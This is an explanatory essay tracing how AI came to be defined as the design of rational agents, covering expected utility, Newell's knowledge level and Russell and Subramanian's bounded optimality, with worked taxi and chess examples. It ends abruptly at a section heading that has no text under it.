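# How artificial intelligence came to be defined as building rational agents

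## What it means to define intelligence as rational action

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines whose behaviour people would call intelligent. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about what "intelligent" should mean. In the 1980s and 1990s, many came to describe the aim as building rational agents, which are systems that use information about their surroundings to choose the actions that can be expected to work best. The computer scientist Jon Doyle proposed in 1983 that the design of rational agents was the core of AI, and that the field's other topics would eventually become separate disciplines. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) treated the whole field as the science of agent design.

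Most of the words in that description have technical meanings, and later disputes, including some about whether advanced AI is dangerous, depend on them.

### Agents, functions and programs

An agent is anything an observer can view as receiving inputs from an environment and acting on that environment. The main worked example in Russell and Norvig is an automated taxi, which was somewhat beyond the technology of 1995. The taxi's environment consists of roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. Its percepts, the inputs it receives at any moment, come from cameras, a speedometer, GPS, sonar and a microphone. Its actions are steering, accelerating, braking and talking to the passenger.

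An agent in this sense does not need to think or even have a goal. Russell and Norvig count a clock as an agent, though it has no percepts and its only action is to move its hands. They offer the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

The agent function is the abstract mapping from everything an agent has perceived so far to its next action. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every possible history of percepts. For the taxi, Russell and Norvig put the input from a single camera at 50 megabytes per second, and by their count an hour of driving would need 2 to the power of 60 × 60 × 50 million rows. That table is far too large to build, so engineers write an agent program, the code that runs on a machine and produces the behaviour described by an agent function. Very different programs can produce the same behaviour.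 For example, a calculator could look up square roots in a list or compute them, and it would display the same digits either way.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on agents with limited computing power, defines the agent function as specifying what the agent does at every time step, including steps when it does nothing because its program is still computing. A taxi that correctly decides to brake, but a second too late, therefore has a different agent function from one that brakes in time.

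Russell and Norvig trace this style of description partly to economics and partly to behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who tried to reduce the psychology of organisms to mappings from stimulus to response. This style appeals to AI researchers because it lets them specify good behaviour before taking a view of what should go on inside the machine. Some researchers at the time thought systems could act well without planning or logical reasoning, and Russell and Subramanian wanted a definition that left room for such systems.

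The performance measure is the standard that someone outside the system uses to score its behaviour. For the taxi, it might combine reaching the right destination, travel time, fuel, traffic violations, safety, comfort and profit. Some of these conflict, so whoever writes the measure has to decide the trade-offs. Russell and Norvig considered asking the agent how well it had done, but rejected the idea because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted something they failed to get.

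The performance measure need not appear in the program. Suppose a taxi follows the rule "if the car in front is braking, brake". Its designers wrote the rule for safety, and an inspector may score the taxi on safety, but the program does not represent safety. Another taxi might store the passenger's destination and search for a sequence of turns that leads there. That taxi has an internal objective, a goal that the system represents and uses to choose actions. The definitions do not require an internal objective to match the performance measure.

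A rational agent picks the available action expected to score best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows.

### Expected utility

The word "expected" in that definition has its mathematical meaning. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the taxi is taking a passenger to the airport and can go through a tunnel or by a slower road. The tunnel takes 20 minutes when it is clear, but there is a 20% chance of a jam, in which case the passenger misses the flight. The slower road always takes 40 minutes, and the passenger catches the flight. Comparing the routes requires a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes.

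| Route | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | Arrives in 20 minutes | 0.8 | 100 |
| Tunnel | Misses the flight | 0.2 | 0 |
| Slow road | Arrives in 40 minutes | 1 | 85 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The tunnel's expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 and the slow road's is 85, so a rational taxi takes the slow road. A change in either the probabilities or the utilities can reverse that choice. If the chance of a jam falls to 10%, the tunnel's expected utility rises to 90, and the tunnel becomes the better route. The tunnel is also better if the passenger is only going to meet a friend and a late arrival is worth 60 instead of 0, because 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

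Real problems have more branches. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of an AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, describes a delivery robot that can take a short route, where it may fall down the stairs, or a much slower long route, where a fall is less likely. The robot can also wear pads, which make a fall less damaging but add weight. These two choices and one uncertain event give eight possible outcomes, each of which needs a utility, but the arithmetic is the same as for the taxi.

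### Why maximize an average?

The figure of 85 for the slow road looks arbitrary, but there is a way to measure such numbers. Frank Ramsey suggested it in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed it. Set the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0. Then offer the passenger a choice between the slow road for certain and a gamble between the 20-minute trip and the missed flight, and adjust the odds until the passenger does not care which. If that happens when the gamble has an 85% chance of the quick trip, the slow road has a utility of 85. (This is also why the two routes tie when the chance of a jam is exactly 15%.)

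The procedure assumes that people should rank gambles by expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 replaces that assumption with conditions on preferences. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms, which in words are these:

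- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option C.

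If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The converse also holds. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A, ending up with A again and less money. The other axioms are harder to defend. Completeness requires a person to be able to rank any two outcomes, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, and it is doubtful that a reasonable person must be able to do this. Continuity implies that some sufficiently small risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars.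 Many people deny this, though they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, which also carries a small risk of death.

Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices. Both options in the first pair include a 66% chance of $2,400. Without that shared part, the first preference means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second means that it is smaller. Some decision theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, and others that independence is too strong.

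The theorem concerns only whether an agent's preferences are consistent, so a taxi that ranked crashes above safe arrivals could satisfy all four axioms. It shows that an observer could write down a utility function for an agent with consistent preferences, but not that the agent stores one or calculates with it. The theorem also requires known probabilities, and a taxi isn't given the true probability of a traffic jam. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a related result in which the probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs, though it requires further axioms.

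The term "utility function" is also ambiguous. In decision theory, it represents what the agent prefers. Russell and Subramanian use it for a standard external to the agent, which defines the problem the agent's designer has to solve. In the airport example, the passenger supplied the numbers, and the taxi might or might not contain them. Russell and Norvig left readers to work out the difference between a performance measure and a utility function in the first exercise of the chapter.

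### Rational is not the same as right

If the chance of a jam is 10%, taking the tunnel is still the rational choice for the taxi, even though the passenger will miss the flight one time in ten. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, finds no traffic nearby, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner at 33,000 feet. An omniscient agent would have stayed on the pavement, but crossing was rational given what the man had perceived and what he knew. Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality from omniscience partly out of fairness and partly because no engineer can design a machine that always does whatever turns out best.

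This does not excuse ignorance that the agent could easily have avoided. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking has not seen a lorry, but still acts irrationally, because looking first would have raised the expected utility. In the taxi example, the chance of a jam is 20%, and the taxi's best expected utility without more information is 85. If it can check a reliable traffic report before choosing, it takes the tunnel when the tunnel is clear and the slow road otherwise, which raises the expected utility to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 85 = 97. Checking the report is therefore the rational action, as long as doing so reduces utility by less than 12 points.

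### What AI had before

Expected utility came into AI from philosophy and economics. The field's older approach was based on logic. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in a formal language. It would act when it could deduce that an action would bring about something wanted. His example was a trip to the airport. The premises include that I am at my desk, the desk and the car are at home, home and the airport are in the same county, one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and I want to be at the airport. From sixteen such premises, the program would deduce that walking to the car and then driving leads to the airport. Under a last rule, if a sequence of actions achieves something wanted, the program is instructed to carry out the first step.

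McCarthy had not yet begun to program the system, and he left open how it would pick the sixteen relevant premises from everything in its memory. But the approach lasted. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) still wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring that a strategy will achieve its assigned goal. In the 1990s, Russell and Subramanian judged that AI's theoretical foundation, if it ever had one, was the rule that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals.

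The two approaches differ because McCarthy's rule requires a guarantee. A taxi that follows the rule with the goal of catching the flight takes the slow road even if the tunnel jams only once in a thousand trips, when the expected utilities are 99.9 for the tunnel and 85 for the slow road. If both routes can jam, the taxi can't deduce that either will achieve the goal, so it has no reason to move. McCarthy had seen part of this problem. He thought a system would need some concept of partial success to reach human-level intelligence, since clear successes are rare on hard problems, but his own work concentrated on a different feature from his list.

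Other researchers in the same decades were building programs to reproduce human thought, which is a different aim again.

Accounts of what AI should be differ on a few points, including who sets the goal and whether the goal is inside the system. People set the goals of both the advice taker and the taxi, but it matters which people. Poole and Mackworth remark in *Planning with Uncertainty* that decisions about aircraft maintenance often aim to maximize a company's profit, with accidents counted as a cost, rather than to minimize accidents as one might hope. The advice taker holds its goal as a sentence in memory and would do nothing without it, whereas a rational agent may have no internal objective at all.

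Defining intelligence as rational action also requires deciding whether to account for limits on computation. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant. Because calculation takes time, Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. One can treat this as an engineering problem, or define rationality relative to the speed of the agent's machine.

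McCarthy wanted programs that would learn from experience as effectively as humans do, and he used ordinary human competence to decide which facts the advice taker could fairly have in memory from the start. Under the rational-agent definition, the standard is instead the agent's performance measure, so a taxi that scores higher is the better taxi even if it drives like no human driver.

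## Newell's knowledge level, 1980

Allen Newell gave the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University on 19 August 1980. Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had earlier worked with Herbert Simon to build the General Problem Solver, a program meant to reproduce human problem solving. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) asked what a machine has when it has knowledge. His answer rested on a definition of rational action that differs from the one AI later adopted.

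### A field that disagreed about knowledge

AI programs of the time stored facts about the world in data structures called representations. Researchers used "representation" almost as a technical term, but they had only an informal notion of the knowledge that a representation held. In February 1980, Ron Brachman and Brian Smith published the replies to a questionnaire they had sent to people working on knowledge representation. The replies, about 80 in all and many on behalf of whole projects, showed no consensus on any question of substance. One respondent called standard practice in the area "the scandal of AI". Newell could not even find underlying issues that divided the respondents.

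AI researchers had also long quarrelled about logic. In 1965, Alan Robinson devised resolution, a proof method suited to machines, and many researchers thought they had a general reasoning engine. Within about five years, it was clear that resolution was too weak to prove theorems that people find hard, or to plan a robot's actions. Many concluded that logic itself was bad for AI.

Others treated representation as almost magical. A favourite example was the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Trying out arrangements leads to an enormous search. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. Nobody knew how to make a program find this second way of representing the problem, and some thought that finding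 it must take a new kind of intelligence.

### A level above the program

Newell's proposal extended an idea that computer engineers already used. The same computer can be described at different system levels, as electrical circuits, as logic that processes bits, or as a program that processes symbols. Each level has a medium (voltages, bits or symbolic expressions), components that process it, rules for assembling the components, and laws that determine how the whole behaves. A programmer can work without knowing about circuits, although everything in the program can also be defined in terms of the level below.

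Newell placed one more level, the knowledge level, directly above the program. At this level, the system is an agent made up of a body, a set of actions and a set of goals. The medium it processes is knowledge, and its law of behaviour is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People use this principle, without any theory of what happens in the brain, when they expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant because she knows where it is and said she would come.

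Newell used "selecting" an action to mean adding it to a set of candidates, and two auxiliary principles help determine what is in that set. The equipotence of acceptable actions means that if two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both. The preference of joint goal satisfaction means that if an agent has two goals, it selects only the actions that lead to both. Suppose a taxi can reach the airport by a tunnel, a motorway or a slow road. If its only goal is to get there, all three routes are candidates, and the principles do not predict which one it will take. If it also has the goal of avoiding tolls and only the slow road is free, the slow road is the only candidate.

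Newell's principle contains no notion of a best action. A three-hour route is as acceptable as a twenty-minute one unless the agent also has a goal such as saving time. The only standard is the agent's own goals, with no separate performance measure. In this respect the principle resembles McCarthy's rule for the advice taker, which also linked actions to goals through what the system knows. But McCarthy's rule was an instruction for a program to follow, while Newell's principle is a law that an observer uses to predict behaviour, however the program works.

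Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. He argued that no finite structure could be that knowledge. In a chess position, for example, a player might work out whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so next move, or whether it could if the bishop moved. The list has no obvious end, and a good player works out the items that matter when they matter. An observer who does not know how the player thinks cannot predict which items these will be, so the observer assumes that the player will work out whatever bears on winning.

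It follows that an agent with a given set of facts counts as knowing everything that can be inferred from them. This is plainly false of people, who do not know all the consequences of a set of axioms they have just read, and philosophers had rejected similar definitions for that reason. Newell accepted the counterexamples and replied that the knowledge level is an approximation. It is good for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms and poor for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. To do better, one has to go down to the symbol level, where some facts take more computation to reach than others. (Later work on bounded optimality would build such costs into the standard of rationality itself.)

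This also gave Newell an answer to the dispute about logic. He argued that logic is the right tool for analysing what a system knows, but whether the system should reason by proving theorems is a separate question that depends on speed and storage.

### The lady or the tiger

The two auxiliary principles do not cover an agent whose goals conflict or one that does not know what its actions will lead to. Newell noted that economists and decision theorists had extended the idea of rational behaviour to such cases by using preferences among goals and calculations of expected value. But he did not think any extension would produce a principle that always determines what an agent does.

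His example was Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king catches his daughter's lover and makes him choose between two identical doors in a public arena. One door leads to a tiger that will kill him, and the other to a lady he will marry. The princess finds out which is which, and that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. She nods slightly toward one door, and her lover goes straight to it. Stockton ends the story by asking which door she chose.

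According to Newell, a model that included everything the princess knew would still not predict her choice. She wants her lover to live, she doesn't want him to marry her rival, and there may be no higher principle that reconciles these wishes. "The dilemma belongs to the princess, not to the scientist," he wrote. He called the knowledge level radically incomplete, because whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at the level of the program. This sets it far apart from the other levels, where a complete description of a system and its starting conditions determines what the system does next.

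In a footnote, Newell rejected using expected-utility theory to fill the gap. The theory would have the princess point to the lady if, for example, the marriage had a utility of 40 for her and her lover's death had a utility of 30. Newell agreed that such formal systems can appear to determine every choice, but said they do so by giving the agent a complete set of preferences that directly specify what it selects in every combination of circumstances. They no longer connect actions to goals through knowledge of the world, so using them "actually abandons the enterprise".

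The footnote is convincing when the only evidence for the preferences is the choice they are meant to explain. Someone who assigns the marriage a higher utility only after learning that the princess pointed to the lady has predicted nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method does better because it measures utilities from some choices and uses them to predict others. However, it assumes that preferences are complete, and Newell doubted that the princess's were. His objection has less force against designers, because the builders of a taxi can decide how it ranks speed against safety instead of having to discover it. Russell and Norvig's later definition sets a standard for designing agents, whereas Newell wanted a law for predicting what agents do.

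### Doyle, Dennett and Rosenschein

Russell and Norvig credit Jon Doyle with the proposal that rational agent design is the core of AI, but Doyle's published proposal was broader. *What is Rational Psychology?* (Doyle, 1983) proposed a branch of mathematics that would classify all possible minds, much as group theory classifies groups. Doyle took the word "rational" from Newton's rational mechanics, where it refers to investigation by reason instead of experiment, and stated that rational psychology "is not the study of rational agents". Its subject was agents of every kind, and Doyle's examples of possible minds included vending machines. Decision theory and game theory would contribute to the field, but Doyle distinguished it from economics because economists studied only rational agents. The paper did much to separate the idea of an agent from human psychology, but it did not make rationality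 the definition of AI.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is much closer to Newell's view. *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* (Young and West, 2018) quotes Dennett's account, in which an observer decides to treat an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Newell had little doubt that he and Dennett were trying to characterize the same class of systems. The main difference he saw was that an observer adopts Dennett's stance, while a system level belongs to the system.

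In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985), Stanley Rosenschein ascribed knowledge to machines that contain no symbols, by analysing knowledge as a relation between the states of a machine and the states of its environment. The usual view in AI is that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing it, or can derive that sentence from others it stores. Suppose a wire in a robot carries a voltage only when there is a wall ahead. On Rosenschein's analysis, a robot in that state knows that there is a wall, although nothing in it resembles a sentence. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, found that knowledge defined by such correlations can satisfy a standard logic of knowledge called S5, in which whatever a system knows is true and the system knows what it does and does not know. A survey section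 headed *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* describes the engineering method that followed. The designer specifies an agent in logic, and a compiler turns the specification into a digital machine that manipulates no symbols and responds within a provable time. These machines do not fit easily into Newell's hierarchy, in which the knowledge level sits directly above the symbol level. They also separate knowledge from rationality, since the wire would carry the same information in a robot with no goals.

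### Sorting programs that learn

The knowledge level soon had a technical use in classifying learning programs. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) pointed out that some programs that researchers called learning systems appear completely static at this level. They therefore don't appear to learn if learning is defined, as seems natural, as any process that increases what a program knows. Dietterich used this observation to classify programs in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. To remove the effects of slow computation, he imagined giving each program unlimited time and memory before it acts. A program learns at the knowledge level if the knowledge one would ascribe to it under those conditions changes. A separate test is whether the principle of rationality predicts the program's behaviour.

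| Example | Does its knowledge change? | Does the principle predict its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| A program that decides whether one object can safely go on top of another | No | Yes |
| Prolog, used as a database of facts and rules | Yes | Yes |
| ID3, which learns categories from examples | Yes | No |

The stacking program starts with a theory from which it can already prove every correct answer. Its training examples help it find a quicker rule, so with unlimited time it would behave the same before and after training. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, can acquire new knowledge. Given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it can conclude that Socrates is mortal but not that Homer is. When a user adds that Homer is a man, it can conclude that Homer is mortal too, as the principle predicts.

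ID3 draws conclusions that its training examples do not imply. In Dietterich's example, it is first given a small red square labeled "pretty", and it then classifies everything as pretty. Next it is given a large black square labeled "ugly". This second example contradicts its earlier conclusion, and the principle of rationality does not determine what an agent should believe after a contradiction. ID3 settles on the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly, although a rule based on size would also fit both examples. Dietterich could explain the new rule only by looking inside the program, which builds the smallest decision tree that fits its data. For programs of this kind, the knowledge level cannot specify what correct learning would be.

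### Is the level real or ascribed?

Newell insisted that system levels "really exist, as much as anything exists". Every object can be described by its mass, but only some electronic circuits can be described as systems of logic gates, so having such a description is a fact about the circuit. Newell thought the same was true of the knowledge level, and he proposed its existence as a scientific hypothesis that might turn out "dead wrong". He also held that at a real level, engineers can routinely build whatever they specify. The knowledge level did badly on this test because, although programmers could assume that whatever they wrote would process symbols, nobody had a comparable way to generate rational systems. Newell admitted that this was "still mostly hope".

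William Clancey, a researcher on expert systems (programs that reproduce the judgements of human specialists), argued that the knowledge level describes an observer's view. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, Clancey (1989) held that observers ascribe knowledge to people to explain their recurrent dealings with their surroundings. He compared knowledge to tennis elbow, which neither the person nor the environment alone can explain, because it results from a history of interaction between them. Similarly, a description of what a physician knows applies to the physician at work among patients and instruments, and there is no matching structure in the physician's head. In a book chapter, also titled *The knowledge level reinterpreted*, Clancey (1993) repeated that building an expert system means developing a model, often for the first time, rather than extracting rules already stored in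 an expert's mind.

Clancey drew support from Newell's own writing, including the remark that an observer and an agent can interact without there being "any physical structure that is the knowledge". Both held that knowledge is ascribed to an agent, so they agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. But Newell thought the agent contains a symbol system that encodes the knowledge and approximately produces the behaviour, so that the knowledge level reduces to the level below. Clancey denied that descriptions of human knowledge reduce to mechanisms inside a person. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the symbolic side against the wider claim that symbol-based models cannot explain how people interact with the world.

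Young and West later defended Newell on pragmatist grounds. They held that a concept's reality depends on its practical effects, so the knowledge level is real in the contexts where it predicts behaviour. For example, if someone knows an answer, we can predict that they can give it, but the time they take depends on lower-level mechanisms. This is a weaker sense of "real" than Newell's, and Dennett could probably have accepted it.

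Predicting an agent's behaviour correctly also does not establish which knowledge and goals the agent has. Dietterich illustrated this with the cartoon cat Garfield, who opens a refrigerator and eats everything in it. An observer would normally conclude that Garfield wants food and knows where to find it, but the behaviour is just as rational if he wants to gain as much weight as possible, or believes the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. The behaviour itself does not rule out these alternatives. Dietterich rejected them because they conflict with what the observer already knows about the world.

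## Rationality under limited computing power

Neither Newell's principle nor the expected-utility definition allows for the time an agent needs to think. The first treats the agent as if it had already worked out everything that follows from its knowledge, and the second as if it had already done every relevant calculation. In 1967, Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. His own theory of rational choice requires the person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his suspicion, which he could not prove, that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

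A computer could in principle find the best move in a chess position by following every line of play to the end, but it would run out of time long before it finished. Russell (2017) pointed out in *Defining Intelligence* that chess is an unusually easy case, because the board is small, the rules are known and both players can see the whole position. He concluded that AI would never get anywhere as a field that builds utility-maximizing agents.

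### From Simon to anytime algorithms

Herbert Simon, Newell's partner on the General Problem Solver, had made a similar complaint about economics in 1955. Economists assumed that people had complete information, perfect foresight and the ability to solve any optimization problem. Simon wanted a kind of rationality that fitted the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms have, and he later called it bounded rationality. Much of his work concerned satisficing, which means searching until an option reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then taking it. For example, someone selling a car might accept the first offer of $5,000 or more. Russell and Subramanian thought this described many real decision makers well but gave little help to someone designing an agent. Simon's methods could sometimes find the best aspiration level, but they took the rest of the agent's design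 as given.

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". AI researchers began to build this idea into programs in the 1980s. Eric Horvitz wrote about "flexible" algorithms in 1987, and Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy described similar "anytime" algorithms in 1988. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. Many chess programs work this way, looking one move ahead, then two, then three, and playing the best move from the last completed search if time runs out.

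An anytime algorithm still needs a way to decide when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked on this problem from 1989 and developed a way for a program to estimate quickly whether a particular computation was likely to change its choice of action. A program can also save deliberation by committing to a plan and not reconsidering it. Horvitz had used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for making the best use of limited reasoning resources on the problems a system is likely to meet. In 1991, Russell and Wefald applied it to an agent whose program is the best one its hardware allows.

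### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian sorted these ideas into four notions in 1995, and argued that only the last could serve as a foundation for AI.

Perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant, fails because the instant passes while the agent is still calculating.

A system has calculative rationality if it eventually returns the choice that was rational when it started deliberating. Russell and Subramanian thought most AI theory since McCarthy had aimed at this. McCarthy wanted to show first that a program could solve a problem in principle, and leave speed for later. But a calculatively rational chess program might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to find the rational move. Researchers usually tried to make such programs fast enough with shortcuts and approximations. Russell and Subramanian suspected that a design chosen without regard to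 time was a poor starting point, but admitted they had not proved this.

Metalevel rationality is one reading of Good's type II rationality. For each decision, the system carries out the sequence of computations that leads to the best result, taking into account the time spent. But choosing that sequence also takes computation, and is often harder than the original decision. Good proposed a fairly practical procedure for choosing which lines of play a chess program should examine, but it was far from optimal, and his definition gave no justification for using it anyway.

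Bounded optimality applies the standard to the program instead. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best among all those its machine can run. In Russell and Subramanian's notation:

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L<sub>M</sub>

Here M is the machine, L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability attached to each. V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility when M runs l in those environments, and "argmax" means the program with the highest average. The definition of perfect rationality looks almost the same, but maximizes over all agent functions, including those that no program on M could produce.

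A best program must exist, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian considered a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, which can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one, which Russell and Subramanian did not identify, has the best expected results under tournament rules.

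A chess program can be bounded-optimal and still play a bad move in some position, because any program that avoided the error would lose more points elsewhere. Russell went further in 2017, saying that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system and that one can only ask which configuration will do best on average. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* makes the related argument that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer.

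Game theorists had also shifted from analyzing actions to analyzing programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated a known number of times, players with unlimited computing power defect in every round. In 1985, Abraham Neyman proved that if the players are simple machines with limited memory, and the number of states each can be in is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

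### Thinking against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the definition with a machine that has three decision rules. Each rule recommends an action, and the rule's quality is the expected utility of that action. The rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run, respectively. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. At the deadline, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has finished computing, and scores zero if it has none.

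If the agent runs all three rules in order, it has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer worth 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds, and one worth 0.5 from 7 seconds onward. The slowest rule would finish at 14 seconds, which is always too late. The expected value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule alone | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second rule alone | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
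| 7-second rule alone | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| All three in order | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The rule with the best answers is worth only 0.21, because it finishes in time on 30% of occasions. A designer who looked only at the quality of the answers would have picked it. The sequence does no better than the 5-second rule alone. They tie because the example sets each rule's quality at exactly a tenth of its running time. Running the quick rule first adds 0.10 because it gives an early answer, and loses 0.10 because it delays the better one. If the quick rule had a quality of 0.3, the sequence would be worth 0.30, while the best single rule would still be worth 0.25.

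A sequence of rules can help only when the deadline is uncertain. If the machine knows when the deadline will come, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but the result loses a fixed amount of value each second, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting the loss over its running time.

Russell and Subramanian tested this on a simulated mail sorter that had to read the zip code on each letter before the next one arrived. The sorter could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network. Both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

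### Deciding what to think about

Metareasoning is computation about which computations to do. Russell asked about chess, "What is worth thinking about?" Working out how to win after a foolish reply is rarely worthwhile, because the opponent probably won't play it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement to the decision, minus a penalty for the deliberation.

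Suppose a taxi at a junction estimates the utility of the left road at 60 and the right road at 50. A detailed traffic simulation would show that the right road is worth 90 with probability 0.2, and 40 otherwise. After running it, the taxi would go right in the first case and left in the second, for an expected utility of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66. If the delay reduces utility by 4, the simulation still raises the taxi's expected utility from 60 to 62, so it is worth running. If no result could have made the taxi turn right, the simulation would have had no value, however much it revealed about the traffic.

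But the taxi also had to work all that out. If doing so lowered the score by 3 points, the total would be 66 − 4 − 3 = 59, and the taxi would have done better to turn left without thinking. It could first estimate whether the analysis was worth doing, but that estimate takes computation too, and so does deciding whether to make it. Metareasoning therefore risks a regress, which may be what Savage had in mind.

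In practice, designers end the regress by giving the program a fixed rule at some level that takes little computation, such as a limit on how far to look ahead. Metalevel rationality can't justify this, because for any particular decision some other computation would probably have been better. Under bounded optimality, a crude rule is justified if the program containing it scores better than the alternatives, where the score accounts for all the time the program spends, both on the problem and on deciding how to approach it. The agent doesn't have to prove this while it runs, because the designer has compared the programs beforehand.

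### Bounded optimality as a definition of AI

According to Furcy's (1999) summary, Russell and Wefald's 1991 book had already proposed redefining AI as the design of bounded-optimal agents. Russell and Subramanian repeated the proposal more cautiously, writing that it "may, or may not, stand the test of time". Their main argument was that a proof of bounded optimality describes a program someone can run, whereas no machine will ever behave as theorems about perfect rationality describe.

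One objection is that somebody has to find the program, which takes some care even for the machine with three rules. With n rules, up to 2<sup>n</sup> sequences remain after discarding those in a bad order. Russell and Subramanian gave a method that avoids checking them all, but its running time depends on the total running time of the rules as well as their number. John Binder showed that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries if it can learn about an arbitrary deadline distribution only by querying it one value at a time. Searching programs in general is much harder than searching ordered lists of rules, and Russell and Subramanian accepted that strict bounded optimality would probably be difficult to achieve in the general case.

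They offered a weaker standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it do at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they judge ordinary algorithms. Ignoring them makes general results possible. For example, a program can run a series of procedures designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If each procedure is the best for its own deadline, then on a machine four times faster the program will match one designed for the actual deadline. However, a program can meet the standard and still be several times too slow for a task such as driving a taxi.

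I think the objection does more damage to bounded optimality as a guide than as a definition.

A goal can be well defined even if nobody knows how to reach it, and bounded optimality at least sets a standard that some program meets. But a designer with two chess programs can tell which is better by playing them against a range of opponents, without knowing anything about the best possible program. The regress also returns in a milder form, because designers have limited time too and must decide how long to keep looking for a better program.

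Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in the same year, still started from perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian predicted that the best designs would be rather arcane and that learning would play a large part in finding them, and this prediction has held up well.

### Are people bounded-optimal?

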